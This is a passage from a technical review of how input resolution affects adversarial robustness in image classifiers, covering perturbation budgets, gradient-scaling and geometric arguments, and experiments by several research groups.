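Singh and colleagues describe two opposing effects of using larger test images. Larger images can raise ordinary accuracy, so more correct predictions could survive an attack. They also make a fixed ℓ∞ budget more powerful, because the attacker can change more values by the full ε. Going from 224 to 320 pixels per side roughly doubles the number of values, from 150,528 to 307,200. At ε = 4/255, this raises the largest possible ℓ2 size of the perturbation from about 6.1 to 8.7.

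At small budgets, the gain in accuracy is the larger effect. Moving from 224 to 320 pixels raises robust accuracy by 1.5 points at 2/255 and 0.5 points at 4/255, but lowers it by 0.8 points at 6/255 and 2.5 points at 8/255. The best size is still above 224 pixels at every budget. Several of the differences are under one point in a test of 5,000 images, so the exact best size at each budget may be partly due to chance.

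High resolution looks less favourable when judged by attack success rates, which can be calculated from the table if the clean and robust figures cover the same images. At 4/255, the attack succeeded on 26.1% of correctly classified images at 224 pixels, 25.5% at 256 and 26.4% at 288. The higher robust accuracy at 288 pixels therefore comes entirely from the network's better clean accuracy. At 8/255, correctly classified images were easier to attack at the highest resolution, with the success rate rising from 59.9% at 224 pixels to 63.9% at 320.

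The smaller images give some support to the opposite trend. Reducing the input from 224 to 192 pixels raised the success rate at 4/255 from 26.1% to 28.5%. But the network had never trained at 192 pixels, and the reduction lowered both detail and input size. It also made objects smaller relative to the patterns the network had learned to detect. Any of these could have made the images easier to attack.

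For ℓ2 attacks, the result depends on how the experimenter scales the budget ε₂ with image size. If ε₂ stays at 2 while the image grows from 224 to 384 pixels per side, the average change allowed per value shrinks and the attack becomes weaker. Singh and colleagues increased ε₂ in proportion to the side length, to about 3.4 at 384 pixels, which kept the MSE constant. With this scaling, higher resolution brought only marginal gains.

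Singh and colleagues point out that this adjustment can also favour the attacker. A budget of 2 allows an attacker to switch four values from 0 to 1, while a budget of 3.4 allows 11. An attacker who concentrates the change on a few values therefore gains from the larger budget, even though the average change per value is the same. They chose the adjustment so that the attacker would at least not become weaker as images grew.

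Networks have become more robust since 2023, but the usual comparisons between them don't vary the resolution. For example, *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) studies four robust ImageNet models trained at 224 × 224 with a perturbation budget of ε = 4/255, and 17 others selected from the public leaderboard RobustBench by their robust accuracy at the same budget. Such comparisons can't show whether newer models also benefit from larger test images, or whether the benefit still disappears at larger budgets.

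### What each measure assumes about visibility

A perturbation budget is usually meant to keep people from noticing the attack. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues argue that scaling the budget with n^(1/p) could correspond to a constant threshold of human perception, because it keeps the ratio of image size to perturbation size constant. They don't claim to have found a measure that matches human vision, and they call finding one a project in its own right.

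None of the four measures depends on where the changes fall, so rearranging the same changes among the pixels can turn a faint speckle into an obvious smudge without altering any of the measures. Visibility also depends on display size. If a large and a small image fill the same area of a screen, the large one can hold finer speckle, which may be harder to see at the same MSE. If each pixel has the same physical size, the larger image covers more of the screen but can't hold finer speckle.

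Comparing image sizes at the same value of a measure therefore means accepting that measure's assumption about visibility. The table shows how the choice of measure affects the comparison. Its last two columns assume a classifier that ignores any new pattern the extra pixels make possible, so any difference between the sizes comes from the measure alone.

| Measure held fixed | What makes two changes equally visible | Easier target when pixels are copied | Easier target when a border is added |
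|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ0 | The same number of changed values, even if they make up a smaller share of the image | Small image, or neither | Neither |
| ℓ2 | The same total squared change, even if it is spread over more values | Small image | Neither |
| ℓ∞ | The same largest change to any value, however many values change | Neither | Neither |
| MSE | The same average squared change, even if it is concentrated in one place | Neither | Large image |

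## Why more pixels can make an attack easier

Extra pixels make new patterns possible, and ordinary networks respond to many of them. An ℓ∞ budget limits the change to each pixel separately, so the attacker can use every extra pixel to shift the network's output a little further.

### How tiny changes add up

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues work out how fast these pushes accumulate. Let d be the number of input values (n in the earlier formulas) and g the gradient of the loss with respect to them. For a small perturbation δ,

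rise in loss ≈ g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + … + g_dδ_d

As with the margin, the attacker does best under an ℓ∞ budget by changing every value by the full ε in the harmful direction, so

largest rise in loss ≈ ε × (|g₁| + |g₂| + … + |g_d|) = ε‖g‖₁

where ‖g‖₁, the ℓ1 norm, is the sum of the absolute values. Random noise of the same size does much less damage because about half of its terms have the wrong sign and most of the effect cancels.

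If a typical entry of the gradient has size a, the ℓ1 norm is about d × a. Extra pixels would make no difference if a shrank in proportion to 1/d. In a newly initialised network, it shrinks only in proportion to 1/√d, so

‖g‖₁ ∝ d × 1/√d = √d

The 1/√d comes from the usual way of choosing a network's starting weights. A neuron with d inputs multiplies each one by a random weight and adds the results. Positive and negative terms partly cancel, so the total is typically about √d times the size of one term. Engineers therefore make the weights about 1/√d in size, which keeps the signal equally strong from layer to layer. With much smaller weights, the signal would fade and a deep network couldn't train. An earlier analysis of linear models left out this scaling and predicted growth in proportion to d.

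The same result holds for deeper networks. The gradient at a pixel is a sum over all the paths from that pixel to the output, and each path contributes the product of its weights. Wider layers create more paths but also have smaller weights. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues show that these two effects cancel exactly, leaving only the 1/√d from the input layer, whatever the depth or width. Their proof covers standard fully connected and convolutional networks, but not residual networks such as ResNet, in which some connections skip layers.

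### A linear example at two sizes

Take a single neuron with weights of size 1/√d and random signs, and treat its output as the margin.

| Invented linear classifier | 32 × 32 × 3 | 224 × 224 × 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Input values, d | 3,072 | 150,528 |
| Size of each weight, 1/√d | 0.018 | 0.0026 |
| Sum of absolute weights, √d | 55.4 | 388 |
| Change in margin from an attack at ε = 1/255 | 0.22 | 1.52 |
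| Typical change from random noise of the same size | 0.004 | 0.004 |
| Budget needed to change the margin by 1 | 4.6/255 | 0.66/255 |

If an image has a margin of 1 at both sizes, an attack at 1/255 fails on the small image and succeeds on the large one. The large image has 49 times as many values, each with a seventh of the weight, so the attack has seven times the effect.

Under an ℓ2 budget, the two images are equally easy to attack. The gradient's ℓ2 norm is 1 at both sizes, so the attacker needs a perturbation with an ℓ2 norm of 1 for either image. The factor of seven applies again if the ℓ2 budget grows with √d to keep the MSE constant.

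The larger input could be the smaller image with every pixel copied into a 7 × 7 block. A classifier that averaged each block would give every copy 1/49 of the original weight, and its minimum ℓ∞ distortion would stay the same, as in the pixel-copying proof. Random weights shrink only to 1/7 of their original size, or about 0.0026. On an unattacked image, the 49 copies have the same value, so their positive and negative weights mostly cancel, leaving a total of about 7 × 0.0026 = 0.018. One pixel in the small image has the same weight, so the two classifiers respond to ordinary images to a similar degree. But an attacker can raise some copies and lower others to match the signs of their weights, and the effects then add up to 49 × 0.0026 = 0.126, seven times as much.

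### What remains after training

The derivation might not apply to a trained network, because training changes the weights. But Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that the average ℓ1 norm of the gradients still grew in proportion to √d in networks they had trained on pixel-copied CIFAR-10 images, after both ordinary training and mild adversarial training. This matches the rise in vulnerability with image size that they found in the same networks.

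The formula for the loss also explains why stronger adversarial training weakened the link between size and vulnerability. Training on an equal mix of clean and slightly perturbed images is approximately the same as minimising

loss + (ε/2) × ‖g‖₁

so adversarial training penalises the quantity that otherwise grows with image size. However, the benefit carries over poorly to new images. As training went on, gradients shrank on the training images but grew on the test images, and the difference between them increased with √d. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues suggest that networks tend to return to their initial behaviour away from the images they trained on.

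Network design also matters. Average pooling, which replaces a group of neighbouring values with their mean, uses weights that shrink in proportion to the number of inputs rather than its square root. In theory, a network that did all its downsampling this way would have gradients that don't depend on image size. When Simon-Gabriel and colleagues trained 20 networks of each type on CIFAR-10, the ones with average pooling were about as accurate as the others and more robust. They were still more vulnerable than the theory predicted, with gradients about ten times as large as before training.

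### Why most points in a large space are near a boundary

The √d argument attributes the vulnerability to the classifier, but Shafahi and colleagues use only the geometry of the space of images to prove a limit that applies to every possible classifier.

A simple classifier might divide images into two classes by whether their average pixel value is above or below 0.5. If an image has d values, each independent and uniformly random between 0 and 1, the average will be very close to 0.5 because high and low values balance out. Its standard deviation is 0.289/√d, which is about 0.5% of the pixel range at 32 × 32 × 3 and 0.07% at 224 × 224 × 3. Changing every value by roughly that amount is enough to move a typical image into the other class.

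A more complicated boundary can't avoid this problem. If a set of images fills at least half of the space, then almost every image in the space is a short distance from that set. Mathematicians call this the concentration of measure. Shafahi and colleagues apply it to the set of images that a classifier assigns to any class other than the correct one. A random image from the correct class is then either misclassified already or within an ℓ2 distance ε of an image that the classifier gets wrong, with a probability of at least

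1 − U × e^(−πε²) / (2πε)

Here U is the highest density of the class, meaning how tightly its images are packed at their most crowded point. Images spread evenly over the whole space have U = 1. The formula is Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues' version. The theorem in the original paper has 2π in the exponent, which doesn't follow from the inequality before it.

With U = 1 and ε = 1, the probability is at least 99.3%. The formula doesn't contain d, so for a fixed ℓ2 budget the guarantee is the same at every image size. As in the linear example, larger images are more vulnerable only if the budget grows to keep the change per value constant.

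The argument requires U to stay bounded as images grow, which is doubtful for photographs. Suppose a class fills a region only a tenth as wide as the full range in every direction, so that its density is 10^d. For a 32 × 32 colour image, the formula then gives no guarantee until ε reaches about 47, and the two most distant possible images are only 55 apart.

Neighbouring pixels in real images are usually similar, and more so at higher resolution, so U probably rises with image size. For the pixel-copied digits, Shafahi and colleagues show that U rises just fast enough to cancel the effect of the extra values. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues found that real image classes also become more concentrated as resolution rises, contrary to the assumption, yet attacks still became easier. The bound therefore can't explain that trend by itself. It is also of little use for ℓ∞ attacks. It gives the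 same ε for ℓ∞ as for ℓ2, and an ℓ∞ change of 1 is the full pixel range.

### Directions in which real images never vary

Haldar and colleagues' explanation works even if real images occupy a tiny part of the space. They distinguish the number of input values from the intrinsic dimension, which is roughly the number of independent directions in which real images vary. A network learns where to put its decision boundary from real images, so in all other directions the boundary is only an extrapolation. Ordinary training does nothing to push the boundary away from real images in those directions, so it may pass very close to them. A larger gap between the two numbers gives the attacker more of these unconstrained directions to use.

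Haldar and colleagues estimated the intrinsic dimension of ImageNet photographs of dogs and churches at three sizes, using three standard methods.

| Image size | Input values | Local PCA | Maximum likelihood | Two nearest neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 × 64 | 12,288 | 12 | 20.9 | 28.9 |
| 128 × 128 | 49,152 | 12 | 21.9 | 30.1 |
| 320 × 320 | 307,200 | 12 | 22.8 | 31.3 |

The number of input values rises 25-fold from the smallest image size to the largest, while the estimates rise by at most 9%. Estimates from different methods differ by more than a factor of two, and the methods may miss subtle variation in fine detail, but an error large enough to explain the difference between the two increases seems very unlikely.

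They then trained ResNet-18 networks to tell dogs from churches at each size, with 30 training runs per size. Clean accuracy was about 99% at all three sizes, but robust accuracy under ℓ∞ PGD with budgets of up to 16/255 fell as resolution rose. The task suits this question because even the 64 × 64 images evidently contain enough detail to solve it. The high clean accuracy also limits any selection effect. But a larger image changes how much of the scene each part of the network covers, so input size isn't the only difference between the runs.

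There is some disagreement about why networks respond to these extra directions. One explanation is that they keep some of their random starting weights, as in the 7 × 7 blocks of the linear example. Haldar and colleagues tested this in simulations and found that smaller starting weights, or a penalty on large weights, made the network only slightly more robust. Their model includes a second explanation, in which groups of similar training images differ by small accidental shifts in the extra directions. The network learns to use these shifts, which makes it easier to attack without making it more accurate. Both explanations could be true, and either could explain why adversarial training helps, since perturbed training images vary in every direction the attacker can use.

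### Attacking the same image before or after enlargement

A more direct test keeps the network and the image content the same and changes only the number of values the attacker controls. Fort (2022), in *Adversarial vulnerability of powerful near out-of-distribution detection*, did this with a vision transformer that takes 384 × 384 images. The task was to detect whether an image came from CIFAR-100, which the network had trained on, or from CIFAR-10, which contains different classes. The detector measures how far an image's embedding is from the clusters for the known classes.

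Both sets contain 32 × 32 images, so software enlarges them before they enter the network. In one version of the attack, Fort changed the 3,072 values of the original image before enlarging it. In the other, he changed the 442,368 values of the enlarged image. Both versions used repeated FGSM steps to make the detector classify CIFAR-10 images as familiar.

The results are in AUROC, the probability that the detector rates a random unfamiliar image as less familiar than a random familiar one. Guessing would give 50%. The attacks had an ℓ∞ size of 1/255. The relative distance is a variant that corrects for how far an embedding is from the training images as a whole.

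| Distance measure | No attack | Attack at 32 × 32 | Attack at 384 × 384 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 97.98% | 93.11% | 41.33% |
| Relative | 97.11% | 90.13% | 71.84% |

With the standard measure, the attack on the small images barely hurt the detector. The attack on the enlarged images made the detector worse than guessing, so the attacked CIFAR-10 images usually looked more familiar to it than real CIFAR-100 images did. Enlarging an image adds no detail, and the detector was equally good at both sizes before the attack, so neither lost information nor a different network can explain the result.

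The larger attack was bound to have some advantage, because ordinary interpolation never increases the largest change to a pixel. An attacker who controls the enlarged image can therefore copy any attack on the small one within the same ℓ∞ budget. The experiment measures how much the attacker gains from patterns that aren't enlarged copies. Fort also found the small images harder to attack at equal ℓ2 size, even though enlarging a perturbation increases its ℓ2 size, which puts the larger attack at a disadvantage. However, the evidence is narrow. It comes from one network, the comparison of sizes used as few as 32 attacked images, and the task was detection instead of classification.

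Given this result, the attacker in Massoli and colleagues' experiment on blurred faces might well have done much worse if they had needed to alter the 16-pixel faces before enlargement. The blurred faces might then not have looked like easy targets.

### Limiting the attacker to coarse patterns

An attacker's freedom can also be restricted without reducing the image's size. *On the Effectiveness of Low Frequency Perturbations* (Sharma, Ding and Brubaker, 2019) limits the attacker to adding the coarsest light-and-dark waves to CIFAR-10 images. The paper tests this against an adversarially trained network, using ten steps of PGD at ε = 8/255.

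| Waves allowed per side | Values the attacker can choose | White-box success | Estimate for images first classified correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 (no limit) | 3,072 | 54.6% | 48% |
| 24 | 1,728 | 48.1% | 40% |
| 16 | 768 | 46.4% | 38% |
| 8 | 192 | 37.0% | 28% |
| 4 | 48 | 26.5% | 16% |

The last column is an estimate because the success rates seem to include images that the network misclassified before the attack. The network misclassified 12.9% of unaltered images, and perturbations transferred from an ordinary network "succeeded" on about 14% of images however many waves Sharma and colleagues allowed. With those errors excluded, cutting the attacker's choices from 3,072 to 48 reduces success by about two thirds.

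Fewer choices made the attack weaker, as expected from the input-size argument, but the limit also changed which patterns the attacker could use. Sharma and colleagues separated the two effects on 299 × 299 ImageNet photographs by comparing limits that left the same number of choices. Attacks confined to coarse waves did better than those confined to fine, intermediate or randomly chosen ones. Against adversarially trained networks, coarse attacks often did better than attacks with no limit at all. An unrestricted attacker could have used the same coarse patterns, so its search must have missed them. Against an ordinary network, limiting the white-box attack to coarse patterns weakened it.

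*Low Frequency Adversarial Perturbation* (Guo, Frank and Weinberger, 2018) measured how much larger a perturbation has to be when the attacker has fewer choices, using the Carlini–Wagner attack on ImageNet photographs.

| Values the attacker can choose | Average MSE | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 150,528 (no limit) | 0.000028 | 100% |
| 2,352 | 0.000069 | 100% |
| 588 | 0.000161 | 95.5% |
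| 147 | 0.000156 | 56.0% |

If the network were equally sensitive in every direction, limiting the attacker to one direction in 64 would multiply the MSE by about 64. Going from 150,528 choices to 2,352 multiplied the MSE by only 2.5. Coarse patterns therefore account for a large share of the network's sensitivity, and the number of pixels greatly overstates how much the attacker gains from fine patterns. The slight drop in MSE in the last row probably occurs because the attack failed on 44% of the photographs and the average likely covers only the easier ones.

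### How both arguments can be right

The earlier estimate of minimum distortion divides the margin by the size of its gradient. An ℓ∞ attack therefore gets easier if the margin shrinks, which can happen when an image loses detail (the weak-feature argument), or if the gradient's ℓ1 norm grows, which can happen when the input has more pixels (the pixel-count argument).

For blurred faces enlarged to a fixed input size, only the weak-feature argument predicts a difference, which is that blurred faces are easier to attack. Training a new network on 32 × 32 photographs instead of 224 × 224 ones may shrink the margin, but it also reduces √d by a factor of seven. If the gradient scales with √d, the smaller images are easier targets only if their margins shrink by more than a factor of seven.

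In simulations with the same model, Haldar and colleagues found that the network became easier to attack when they added input values but kept the intrinsic dimension at 100. Raising the intrinsic dimension while keeping 2,000 input values moved the classes further apart and made the network harder to attack.

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that vulnerability also rose with input size for real photographs. They took about 80,000 ImageNet pictures in 12 broad classes at 256 × 256, downsampled them to several smaller sizes, and trained networks at each size. With adversarial training, however, the networks for full-sized photographs achieved better combinations of accuracy and robustness than those for the downsampled copies. Size had made almost no difference to that trade-off on pixel-copied images, whose larger versions contain no extra detail. Real detail therefore seems to help a network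 resist attacks, but under ordinary training the vulnerability added by the extra pixels outweighs that benefit.

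## Experiments that retrain the model at each resolution

The June 2026 study by Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues appears to be the broadest test of whether added detail can outweigh the effect of extra pixels.

### The same photographs at four sizes

The researchers built three datasets by downsampling large images to 64, 128, 256 and 400 pixels per side. VegSeed contains 4,500 photographs of 15 kinds of vegetable seed, and Food-30 contains 15,000 photographs of 30 dishes. ResynthDB contains 17,411 pictures from ten AI image generators, and the task is to identify which generator made each picture. The split into training and test images was the same at every size.

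The experiments used four network designs. Three of them, ResNet-50, MobileNetV3-Small and EfficientNetV2-Small, are convolutional networks that were trained first on ImageNet and then on the new images. The fourth is a small trainable classifier on top of CLIP, an image encoder that was trained on captioned pictures and whose weights stayed fixed. Each design came in four versions: one with ordinary training, one with adversarial training, one that compressed every image with JPEG first, and one that removed noise first. In total there were 192 networks, each trained and tested at a single image size.

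The researchers used PGD to estimate minimum distortion, the smallest change to an image that makes the network's answer wrong. They set the ℓ2 budget to 1,000, which imposes no limit because two 400 × 400 colour images can be at most 693 apart. They tuned the step size to keep the changes small, allowed up to 5,000 steps, and stopped the search as soon as the answer became wrong.

They summarised each network with a number they call MSE₉₀:

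MSE₉₀ = the smallest MSE that is enough for the attack to succeed on 90% of the images the network first classified correctly

A lower MSE₉₀ means the network is easier to attack. The table gives some of the values, in millionths, with pixel values from 0 to 1.

| Network and dataset | 64 | 128 | 256 | 400 | Fall from 64 to 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, Food-30 | 13.5 | 4.86 | 2.08 | 1.72 | 8-fold |
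| ResNet-50, Food-30, adversarially trained | 316 | 149 | 86.5 | 56.8 | 6-fold |
| ResNet-50, ResynthDB | 6.93 | 1.92 | 0.082 | 0.053 | 132-fold |
| ResNet-50, ResynthDB, adversarially trained | 51.5 | 8.13 | 0.935 | 0.219 | 235-fold |
| EfficientNet, ResynthDB | 6.36 | 3.52 | 2.27 | 0.758 | 8-fold |

Food-30 and ResynthDB give 32 combinations of dataset, design and defence. In all 32, MSE₉₀ was lower at 400 pixels than at 64, and in 30 it fell with every increase in resolution. On VegSeed, the most robust network at 64 pixels had an MSE₉₀ about 15 times that of the most robust network at 400. For the most robust networks, the trend also held at attack success rates other than 90%.

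No defence reversed the trend, but adversarial training greatly increased robustness at every size. On Food-30, it multiplied ResNet-50's MSE₉₀ by 23 at 64 pixels and by 33 at 400. The adversarially trained network at 400 pixels had about four times the MSE₉₀ of the ordinary network at 64, so the training method mattered more than the resolution for this design and dataset.

Some of these perturbations are too small to store in an ordinary image file, which usually records each colour value as one of 256 levels. An MSE of 0.053 millionths corresponds to a typical change of about 0.06 of a level. A value must change by at least half a level to survive rounding, and at most about 1.4% of the values can have changed that much. An attacker would therefore have to feed unrounded numbers directly into the network. On Food-30 at 64 pixels, the typical change for the ordinary ResNet-50 was 0.94 of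 a level, so much more of the perturbation could survive rounding.

### The same results in ℓ2

The paper doesn't give its results in ℓ2, but they follow from the MSE₉₀ values by arithmetic. If n is the number of pixel values, then

ℓ2 size at 90% success = √(n × MSE₉₀)

The conversion is exact because ℓ2 and MSE rank perturbations in the same order when the images are all one size. For the ordinary ResNet-50 on Food-30 at 64 pixels, the conversion gives √(12,288 × 0.0000135) = 0.41.

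| Network and dataset | 64 | 128 | 256 | 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, Food-30 | 0.41 | 0.49 | 0.64 | 0.91 |
| ResNet-50, Food-30, adversarially trained | 1.97 | 2.71 | 4.12 | 5.22 |
| ResNet-50, ResynthDB | 0.29 | 0.31 | 0.13 | 0.16 |
| ResNet-50, ResynthDB, adversarially trained | 0.80 | 0.63 | 0.43 | 0.32 |
| EfficientNet, ResynthDB | 0.28 | 0.42 | 0.67 | 0.60 |

The direction reverses on Food-30, where the networks trained on large photographs are harder to attack than those trained on small ones, as measured by the ℓ2 norm. On ResynthDB, ResNet-50 is still easier to attack at 400 pixels than at 64, but EfficientNet is harder to attack at 400.

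An image has 39 times as many values at 400 pixels as at 64, so the ℓ2 size rises whenever MSE₉₀ falls by a smaller factor. The three convolutional designs give 24 combinations of dataset, design and defence on Food-30 and ResynthDB. The ℓ2 size rises in 16 of them, including all 12 on Food-30. The other eight are all ResNet-50 or MobileNet on ResynthDB, and the ℓ2 size falls in seven of these and stays level in one.

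The 2.2-fold rise in ℓ2 size for ResNet-50 on Food-30 lies between two simple cases. If the larger photographs contained only copied pixels and the network averaged each block, MSE₉₀ would stay the same and the ℓ2 size would grow 6.25-fold, in proportion to the width. If the network instead followed the √d theory and kept the same margins, the ℓ2 size would stay the same and MSE₉₀ would fall 39-fold. The extra pixels weakened the network less than the √d theory predicts, perhaps because the extra detail widened its margins.

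ResNet-50 on ResynthDB did worse than either case. Its estimated minimum ℓ2 distortion, the margin divided by the length of the margin's gradient, apparently fell by almost half. Under the √d theory, extra pixels alone wouldn't cause this drop. EfficientNet's estimate roughly doubled on the same images, so the network's design must matter as well as resolution.

For copies of one photograph, MSE seems the fairer measure. A fixed ℓ2 budget would allow 39 times the MSE on the 64-pixel copy, which would look far more damaged at the same display size. The finding that attacks get easier therefore holds for an attacker with the same average change per value, but not for one with a fixed total change, except on some networks that identify image generators. An ℓ∞ budget would probably give results closer to those for MSE, since it also limits the change per value, but the study didn't test one.

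### Other differences between the sizes

The selection effect could exaggerate the trend, since the small-image networks typically classified fewer images correctly before the attack.

Adversarial training may also have been weaker for large images. The training attack took up to 200 steps with a step size of 0.01. If that was the ℓ2 length of each step, as is common in this kind of attack, no training perturbation could exceed an ℓ2 size of 2. That limits the MSE to 326 millionths at 64 pixels and 8 millionths at 400. The networks for large images would then have trained against much fainter perturbations, which could account for part of their lower MSE₉₀. Weaker adversarial training can't explain the trend in the ordinary networks, because they were not adversarially trained.

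The CLIP networks are a special case because CLIP always receives a 224 × 224 image. Software enlarges the 64-pixel and 128-pixel photographs and shrinks the others, while the encoder's weights stay the same. This resembles the design of the face study, but the paper doesn't make clear whether the attacker alters the photograph before or after this resizing.

If the attacker alters the image before resizing, the number of values varies as it does for the other networks, and the ℓ2 size of the alteration rises with resolution in all eight combinations. If the attacker alters the image after resizing, every image has 150,528 values and the ℓ2 size falls as resolution rises in all eight. On Food-30 with ordinary training, the ℓ2 size would fall from 0.77 to 0.30. This would be direct evidence that blurred images can be harder to attack at a fixed input size, the opposite of what Massoli and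 colleagues found with most of their attacks on faces.

Some of the fall in MSE₉₀ in the CLIP results may also come from how it is measured. The encoder receives nearly the same detail from a 256-pixel photograph as from a 400-pixel one, because both shrink to 224 pixels. Yet MSE₉₀ was lower at 400 pixels in all eight combinations, by a factor of 1.5 to 2.8. If the attacker alters the photograph before it shrinks, some of its pixels may have little influence on the result. Those pixels would lower the average without affecting the network, much as the grey border did in the example with digits.

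### Weak cues in detailed images

The fall in MSE₉₀ was largest on ResynthDB. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues suggest that higher resolution may increase vulnerability more when classification relies on weaker cues. Each generator made its pictures from 100 text prompts, so a picture's subject probably gives little clue to which generator made it, and a network has to rely on subtler differences in style or fine texture.

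A comparison between datasets fits this suggestion. The ordinary ResNet-50's MSE₉₀ was about twice as high on Food-30 as on ResynthDB at 64 pixels, and 33 times as high at 400 pixels. Downsampling may remove faint traces of the generator and leave the network to rely on coarser differences. More of those traces remain at 400 pixels, and they may be predictive but easy to change, like the fragile features that Ilyas and colleagues describe. This is only a possible explanation, because the study didn't measure which features the networks used.

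If this is right, the usual explanation is partly right about weak features, but they are not linked only to low resolution. The more detailed images contain more information about the generator, and that information may be what makes the networks easy to fool.

Under a weak attack, a small-image network can also classify fewer images correctly than a large-image network even if it resists the attack better, because most small-image networks are less accurate on clean images. Suppose that a large-image network classifies 90% of clean images correctly and a small-image network 75%. Even if a very weak attack never fools the small-image network, the large-image network remains more accurate until the attack succeeds on about 17% of the images that the large-image network originally classified correctly.

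### Whether geometry explains the trend

The concentration argument assumes that each class stays spread out as images grow. The researchers tested this by fitting a box around the images of each class, aligned with the directions in which those images vary most. They then calculated

λ = −ln(volume of the box) / n

A higher λ means the class fills a smaller share of the space. The geometric mean of the box's widths is e^(−λ) times the full pixel range.

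| Average over classes | 32 × 32 | 48 × 48 | 64 × 64 | 96 × 96 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VegSeed, λ | 0.80 | 1.34 | 1.82 | 2.91 |
| Food-30, λ | 0.82 | 1.17 | 1.53 | 2.27 |
| ResynthDB, λ | 1.28 | 1.66 | 2.02 | 2.70 |

On Food-30, the average width shrinks from 44% of the pixel range at 32 × 32 to 10% at 96 × 96. With classes this compact, the bound guarantees successful attacks only if the MSE exceeds about λ/π. At 64 × 64, this threshold is 0.49, more than 1,500 times the MSE₉₀ of even the adversarially trained ResNet-50. The theory therefore can't explain why attacks succeeded with such small changes.

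The growth of λ is less certain than it looks in the table, because part of it may come from having fewer images per pixel value at higher resolutions. The method needs more images than pixel values, so the researchers expanded each class to at least 30,000 images with flips, rotations, crops and other alterations. That is almost ten images per pixel value at 32 × 32 but only slightly more than one at 96 × 96. When images barely outnumber the possible directions, some directions can look almost flat by accident, which makes the box too small. The researchers treat the extra images as a numerical aid rather than a faithful sample of each class.

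Compact classes don't guarantee that a robust network exists, because the classes must also be far enough apart. The researchers consider this generally impossible to check for real photographs. They leave open whether the trend comes from geometry, the images themselves or the design of neural networks.

### Forcing a particular wrong answer

Targeted attacks also became easier as resolution rose, by the same measure. The table compares targeted and untargeted attacks on the most robust network at each size, using the MSE needed for 90% success averaged over the target classes.

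| Targeted MSE divided by untargeted MSE | 64 | 128 | 256 | 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VegSeed | 3.82 | 3.32 | 2.17 | 2.25 |
| Food-30 | 3.56 | 3.17 | 2.92 | 2.63 |
| ResynthDB | 3.46 | 2.27 | 2.52 | 3.90 |

The relative penalty for choosing the wrong answer fell on VegSeed and Food-30, then rose again on ResynthDB. The researchers think the perturbations on ResynthDB were so small that the ratio became sensitive to numerical error.

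They also prove that this cost should eventually become negligible. In ℓ2, the extra distance needed to reach a particular class is at most about

√(ln(1/V) / π)

where V is the smallest share of the space of possible images that the network assigns to any class. This doesn't depend on image size. If 30 classes had equal shares, it would be about 1.04. On Food-30, however, the difference between the targeted and untargeted ℓ2 sizes was about 1.7 at 64 pixels and 3.2 at 400. These are differences between two 90% thresholds, so they don't test the theorem exactly, but a constant extra distance is a poor description of them. The proof also needs the density of each class to stay bounded, which the box measurements contradict.

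The direction of the result agrees with Massoli and colleagues' targeted embedding attack on their base network, which also worked better on sharper faces.

### Earlier experiments with a turning point

Two earlier studies found that the smallest images weren't always the hardest to attack. In *Towards Understanding Adversarial Examples Systematically*, Sun, Zhu and Lin (2019) resized MNIST handwritten digits, SVHN house numbers and CIFAR-10 photographs to a range of sizes. They trained similar networks at each size and counted how many correctly classified images stayed correct under attack. Robustness generally fell as the images grew, but for every attack except Carlini–Wagner, it was also poor at the smallest sizes and rose before it fell.

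Sun and colleagues suggest that networks for very small images overfit, meaning that they learn patterns in the training images that don't hold in new ones. They cite the lower accuracy on unattacked images at these sizes as evidence. But accuracy would also fall if the images no longer contained enough detail to separate the classes. To show overfitting, they would have had to compare accuracy on the training images with accuracy on new ones.

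Another experiment in the same paper fits poorly with the overfitting explanation. Sun and colleagues varied the number of training images and found that robustness was high with the smallest training sets, fell as the sets grew, and recovered as they grew further. Overfitting is normally worst with few training images, so it should have made the networks trained on the smallest sets the easiest to attack.

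The turning point could arise because shrinking a 32 × 32 photograph removes detail, while enlarging it only adds pixels. Robustness would then be highest near the original size.

Pan and Zufelt (2020), in *On Intrinsic Dataset Properties for Adversarial Machine Learning*, trained networks on CIFAR-100 at 16, 32 and 64 pixels and attacked them with FGSM, PGD, DeepFool and the basic iterative method, which repeats FGSM in small steps. Without a defence, the networks for the original 32-pixel images were the most accurate under every attack at every ℓ∞ budget tested, from 2/255 to 16/255.

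On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a similar set of clothing pictures, the smallest size, 14 pixels, did best with one exception. These tasks are simple enough that a 14-pixel image may still contain most of the detail a network needs. CIFAR-100 has 100 classes, some as similar as otters and beavers, so halving the image size probably removes more of that detail.

Pan and Zufelt report robust accuracy, so the 16-pixel networks may have done badly on CIFAR-100 partly because they were less accurate even without an attack. Pan and Zufelt propose that smaller images force a network to learn a better representation of simple pictures, while networks trained on larger images may overfit. Sun and colleagues, by contrast, attribute the weakness of networks at the lowest resolutions to overfitting. Neither study measured overfitting directly.

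The other two datasets add little evidence about undefended networks. On CIFAR-10, no network for resized images got above 65% accuracy unless it started from weights trained on the 32-pixel images, so the sizes didn't get equal training. On ImageNet photographs at 56, 112 and 224 pixels, the attacks cut accuracy to 3.1% or less at every size, which is too low to show a trend.

### When a defence reverses the order

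Pan and Zufelt also processed the attacked images before classification, using either JPEG compression or total variation minimisation (TVM), which is designed to smooth an image but keep its main edges. With these defences, larger images usually did better at small budgets. On MNIST, for budgets up to 8/255, TVM harmed the 14-pixel digits more than the attack did. A 56-pixel digit has more pixels per stroke, so smoothing can remove much of a perturbation without destroying the shape.

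The advantage of higher resolution often disappeared at large perturbation budgets. On MNIST with the TVM defence, multi-step attacks at 16/255 sharply reduced the accuracy of the 56-pixel networks, and the 14-pixel networks did much better. The same happened on Fashion-MNIST with both defences and every attack except DeepFool.

On ImageNet, the results depended heavily on the defence. With TVM, the 224-pixel photographs had the highest accuracy at every budget, although their accuracy fell most steeply as the budget grew. With JPEG, they did very poorly at 8/255 and 16/255. On CIFAR-100 with TVM, the 32-pixel images stayed ahead in almost every case, leading the 16-pixel images by 14% and the 64-pixel images by 2–5% at small budgets.

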